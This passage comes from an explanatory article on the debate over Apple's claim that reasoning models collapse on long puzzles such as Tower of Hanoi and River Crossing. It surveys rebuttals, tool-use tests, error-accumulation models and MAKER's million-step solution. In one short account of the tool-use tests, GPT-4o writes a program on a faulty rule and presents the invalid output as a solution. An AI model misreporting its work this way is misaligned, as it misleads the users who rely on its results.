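The cuts forced the authors to revise part of their argument. To illustrate inconsistent failures, the earlier version compared 15 disks with eight, while the current one compares 12 with 10. A full solution for 15 disks would need about five times the token limit, which could explain why a model behaved differently there. The current version also places the complete collapse of both kinds of model at eight or more disks and 30 or more blocks. The earlier version's examples were above 15 disks and above 40 blocks.

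The authors also ran an experiment on random sampling. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer offers many chances for an unlucky choice. To remove this randomness, they ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token. It then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. In Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks, whereas with sampling it had solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and collapsed only at 30 blocks.

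Shojaee and colleagues conclude that sampling is not the main cause and that the collapse comes at "roughly the same points" without sampling. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not fit a change from 30 blocks to four. A model at temperature zero also gives essentially the same answer every time, so repeated attempts reveal little more about each puzzle.

Khan and colleagues' complaint about missing error margins matters less. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle, its true success rate could still be as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. This makes the exact point of collapse uncertain but doesn't cast doubt on the overall decline.

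In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues therefore conceded the error in their data by removing the puzzles that no model could have solved, but they kept the claim of a collapse. The abstract's milder wording was already in the version they posted on 7 June 2025, before Lawsen's comment appeared, so it is not a further concession.

### Programs instead of lists of moves

Opus and Lawsen also changed the form of the answer. They asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua to print the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but give no figures and admit in a footnote that they could not afford enough trials. They say they used "the same models" as Apple, but of the four they name, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in Apple's study.

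The Lua result is plausible, but it is weak evidence against Apple's claim that a model cannot reliably carry out a procedure over hundreds of steps. The program is a few lines long, appears in many textbooks and is the same for 15 disks as for three, so writing it shows only that a model knows the method and can state it. Apple's experiment suggested that knowing the method was not the obstacle, since accuracy barely changed when the prompt supplied it.

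Khan and colleagues go further and let models run their programs. Without tools, o4-mini failed on every River Crossing puzzle beyond the trivial ones, including the one with five pairs and a three-person boat. With Python, o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved that puzzle and smaller ones. They typically wrote a breadth-first search, which checks every position reachable in one move, then every position reachable in two, and so on until it finds the goal.

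Both models judged the puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat too large for an exhaustive search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty rule and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty rule, but it simulated the crossing, found the mistake and switched to a method that moves people in pairs. Khan and colleagues call the first behaviour "first-order agency" and the second "second-order agency", and argue that Apple's test measured the models' lack of tools rather than a limit of reasoning.

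Their evidence comes from a handful of conversations with ChatGPT, too few to establish a general difference between the two models. The 20-pair puzzle is also easier than it sounds, because the ferry routine solves it. The five-pair result is more useful because o4-mini failed that puzzle without Python and solved it with Python.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would bypass the ability they meant to measure, following a long series of steps in the model's own chain of thought. That is a fair answer for the narrow claim, just as it is fair to ban calculators from a test of long division. But the paper also draws conclusions about "generalizable problem-solving capabilities", and writing, testing and repairing a search program is a general way to solve problems. Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when ordinary chatbots already come with a code interpreter.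 Khan and colleagues propose testing every model with and without tools, which would test the two claims separately.

### Rerunning the puzzles with repairs

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested several of these objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Apple had not tested, using Apple's prompts with small changes.

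For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers no longer asked for the whole solution at once. They gave the model the current position, asked for only a fixed number of moves, and started the next request from wherever those moves had led. They ran 10 trials for each size from three to 10 disks. The model succeeded less often as the number of disks grew, and it failed consistently from about eight disks, near the point where Apple's models had collapsed.

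In a second set-up, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. This worked worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal.

Because no single answer had to be long, these results suggest that output limits and a reluctance to write long answers do not fully explain the collapse. In the first set-up, the model also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret this as the model giving up on a task it judged beyond its abilities, though a token count cannot show that.

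The experiment has gaps. The researchers did not run Gemini on the whole puzzle in one answer, so they could compare its results on the split task only with Apple's results for Claude and DeepSeek, which they estimated from the published graphs. Splitting the task may also have made it harder in one respect, because the model had to work out from each new position which part of the plan came next. One bad move still ruined a trial, so a small chance of error on each move could still add up.

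For River Crossing, they tested only solvable puzzles, with boats for two to four people and between two and 100 pairs, again running 10 trials of each. Gemini did well with the two-person and four-person boats. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 correct trips. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four and five pairs and a three-person boat.

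Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty of mid-sized river-crossing puzzles to the number of valid solutions, which they say is very small at five pairs and larger beyond that. As an example of an easier puzzle, they give one with more than five pairs and a three-person boat, which has no solution by their own rule. The ferry routine is a simpler explanation for the success with 100 pairs, because a model that finds the routine only has to repeat it. A long answer is evidently no obstacle when every step follows the same pattern. Tower of Hanoi also follows a fixed rule, but the solver has to keep track of a changing arrangement of disks.

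The study thus supports the objection about impossible puzzles and largely rejects the one about output limits. It goes too far in attributing Apple's River Crossing failures to unsolvable cases, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed at three pairs with a two-person boat, a puzzle that gave Gemini little difficulty. The early collapse on River Crossing was therefore a weakness of the models Apple tested, and even in 2025 not all reasoning models shared it.

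## The dispute over whether reasoning models generalize

The models Apple tested still fail at Tower of Hanoi well before they reach their output limits, so the remaining dispute is about what that failure means. Researchers at Apple had argued since 2024 that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data, and *The Illusion of Thinking* extends that argument to reasoning models. Many of their critics accept that the models failed but attribute the failure to small mistakes in carrying out a long task.

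### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used questions from GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 language models, most of them small open ones. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on the new versions, but 21 of the 25 did better on the originals. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Scores fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did.

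The researchers also made questions longer. One question was about the price of a 60-minute phone call whose per-minute rate drops after 10 minutes. A harder version added a second rate cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest also added a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell with each addition, by a larger amount each time.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a question lowered the accuracy of every model, by over 65% in the worst case (Phi-3-mini). In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, mostly did not help, though a few otherwise weaker models improved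 a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. The changed-number results weakly support this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test on 20 of the open models. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent tests. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

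The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight cases. Five of the eight also showed no significant change under any of four reworded prompts. With only 100 templates, the re-evaluation could have missed a small real drop, so it does not prove that the other models were unaffected. But it leaves little basis for a claim about language models in general.

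Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses, which remain the better evidence. However, school problems rarely include useless facts, so a model may treat every number as something it should use. Failing to judge relevance in this way does not show that the model cannot do the arithmetic or follow the steps.

### What counts as generalizing

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and connect it with "length generalization", the ability to apply known steps to larger inputs. *The Illusion of Thinking*, which shares several authors with GSM-Symbolic, tests that ability. By this definition, a model that solves a puzzle with five disks but fails with ten has failed to generalize, whatever the cause. Shojaee and her co-authors go further and suggest that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers". On her website, Shojaee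 describes her work more modestly, as developing better algorithms for symbolic reasoning and discovery while studying language models' "current limitations".

Gary Marcus sees the puzzle results as confirming an argument he has made for decades, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training examples and break down outside it. Shojaee and colleagues cite his book *The Algebraic Mind* when they call for more research on how models manipulate symbols. Marcus also argues that language models are not a direct route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The Apple paper mentions only that some researchers see reasoning models as a step towards more general AI.

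Marcus's explanation fits River Crossing if larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web. It fits Tower of Hanoi less well, because the method appears in many textbooks and the models could state it. The explanation is also hard to test without access to the training data, because one can always claim that the puzzles a model solved were within its training range and those it failed were outside it.

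Lawrence Chan and the software engineer Sean Goedecke argue that failure at long puzzles is weak evidence about reasoning in general. People also make mistakes when they write out hundreds of moves by hand, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. This objection depends on the empirical claim that the models had the right method but made mistakes applying it.

### Whether small errors explain the collapse

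Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability p, that errors are independent and that it never corrects one. It then solves a tower of N disks with probability

p^(2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Success at p = 0.99 | Success at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model's error rate per move is constant, each extra disk roughly squares its success rate, because it doubles the number of moves. Accuracy can then seem to collapse suddenly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks. Squaring that gives a success rate of about 3.3% for nine disks, at which 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time. R1's collapse at nine disks is therefore no evidence that its error rate changed between eight and nine.

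This also makes the first failure moves less surprising. At p = 0.99, the first error comes at move 100 on average, but the spread is wide. About 39% of attempts go wrong before move 50, while 37% get past move 100. A model could easily fail before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10, even if it applied the same method equally well to both.

But a constant per-move accuracy p cannot explain all of Claude's results. Claude solved five disks almost perfectly, which suggests a p close to 0.999. At that rate, only about 4% of its attempts with eight disks would go wrong in the first 40 moves, yet "The Illusion of Thinking" puts the typical first failure at around move 40. Its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger tower. The River Crossing results fit even worse. A first failure at move 4 implies roughly one error in every four moves, which is too many to be occasional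 slips in carrying out a correct method.

The experiment at temperature zero does not settle the matter. Even without randomness, the most likely token can be wrong, and such errors can accumulate over hundreds of moves.

### Measuring execution separately

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. To separate the two, they designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, it receives one or more of these words and must look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

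They begin with the same simple model of errors. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that a model can complete with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, H is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times longer, so a model may be much closer to solving a long puzzle than its score of zero suggests.

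In the experiments, p did not stay constant. When they answered without a chain of thought, nearly all the models got the first step right, but their accuracy on individual turns then fell. Even the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models could handle a long record if it was correct, but they still did worse when it contained mistakes.

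Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This makes self-conditioning a doubtful explanation for Apple's results, which came mainly from reasoning models. But the finding doesn't rule it out, because Sinha and colleagues removed the chains of thought from earlier turns, whereas Apple's models had to write everything in one answer, with any earlier mistakes still in the context.

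The researchers also measured how many steps a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six steps, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. Such large differences between models released within about a year of one another are evidence against a fixed barrier. But a step in this task is easier than a move in Tower of Hanoi. Numbers can be added in any order or in separate groups, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the moves before it.

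### Errors that build up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the slip explanation on Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk solution and varied c. They numbered the disks in random order so that the models could not recite a memorized list, and gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the rightmost 1, whose position gives the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

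Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to attention, which a transformer uses to select the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. On these tasks, attention should pick out a few tokens and ignore hundreds of similar ones. If it gives the irrelevant tokens slightly too much weight, the small errors add up, and past a threshold the model outputs a wrong token.

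Their formula for accuracy has two parameters. One is a noise rate, r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. With q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

The table compares this curve with a constant error rate, with both set to give 63% accuracy at 100 steps (r = 0.0001).

| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
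| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then falls steeply. Claude's Tower of Hanoi results are closer to this pattern, with near-perfect accuracy at five disks and almost none at eight. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula fits the Tower of Hanoi data well, while a constant, independent error rate does not. They conclude that the collapse comes from small random errors and not from a failure of reasoning.

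The fit makes their explanation credible but doesn't prove it. A curve with two adjustable parameters can match many kinds of gradual decline, and a different assumption about how the noise grows gave about as good a fit. They also did not observe the noise inside the models. Their most practical evidence comes from multiplication. When prompted to label each digit with its place value, which makes the relevant digits easier to pick out, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

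One exception partly supports Shojaee. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors followed no regular pattern, but it fitted when the prompt prescribed a specific method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro had been switching methods depending on the length of the numbers. That would be a different fault from making occasional slips in one sound method, and it resembles the claim in "The Illusion of Thinking" that models reason inconsistently as problems grow.

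### A million moves without an error

If the models fail because of small errors, catching those errors should let them solve much larger puzzles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, inside a system called MAKER.

MAKER prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found such replies were more often wrong. It repeats the prompt until one answer has three more votes than any other, then includes the new position in the next prompt.

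If the only competitor to the right answer is a single wrong one, the chance of completing s steps with a winning margin of k votes is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

If a model has a 0.999 probability of getting each move right, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves alone. With voting that requires a three-vote lead for each move, the chance is about 99.9%. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, so it cannot make up for a model's inability to find the right move. It also requires errors to be mostly independent, but some were correlated, and one step took 18 rounds to decide.

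The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, so larger towers are not harder for a model that is given the strategy and one position at a time. The difficulty in Apple's test more likely came from having to track the position and the unfinished parts of the plan over a long answer.

An earlier test shows how much the rest of MAKER contributes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, and it failed at about eight disks. As in MAKER, the model received the current position, but it had to work out where it was in the plan, and nothing corrected its mistakes.

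MAKER supplies the plan, the memory and the error correction, so the model only has to apply a short rule. Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately isolated execution from insight, and they take no position on whether models really think. Their result is strong evidence that errors in single steps need not limit what a larger system can do, but it provides no evidence that a model can organize a long task by itself.

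### Newer models and tools

The problem persists in later models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of two frontier models on circuit problems of increasing depth, which require longer chains of dependent steps. Without tools, the models got 1% of the deepest problems right. When they could write and run code, they solved 44 of 50, or 88%. The problems differ from Apple's puzzles, but they show the same steep decline in models that were among the strongest available in early 2026.

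In reply to their critics, Shojaee and colleagues ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code or coordinate several tools. But on the circuit problems, models with tools did write working code for tasks they could not carry out themselves. A model can evidently be much better at describing a procedure than at executing it step by step.

Shojaee and colleagues also argue that a model can operate tools without understanding the problem. They compare this to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. But the comparison also weakens their own test. The person follows the rules perfectly without understanding Chinese, so executing a supplied algorithm perfectly would not show that a model has understanding, and executing it poorly does not show that the model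 lacks it.

Progress in mathematics is the strongest reason to doubt that reasoning models face a general barrier. Since the Apple paper appeared, AI systems have gone from winning olympiad medals to proving results that had been open for decades. Such proofs need long chains of correct and often novel steps, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models only replay reasoning from their training data. But a system searching for a proof can make many attempts and discard the ones that fail checking, while the models Apple tested had to get every move right in one answer. A system that succeeds in mathematics could therefore still be unreliable on long routine tasks.

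Researchers also have no agreed way to judge reasoning from such mixed results. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, that the field lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Some newer tests at least separate the possible causes of failure. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the optimal strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and requires it to write the position after every move. A grader can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the board. For Checker Jumping, this is also a fairer test of execution than Apple's, which supplied a search procedure instead of a rule for choosing the next move.
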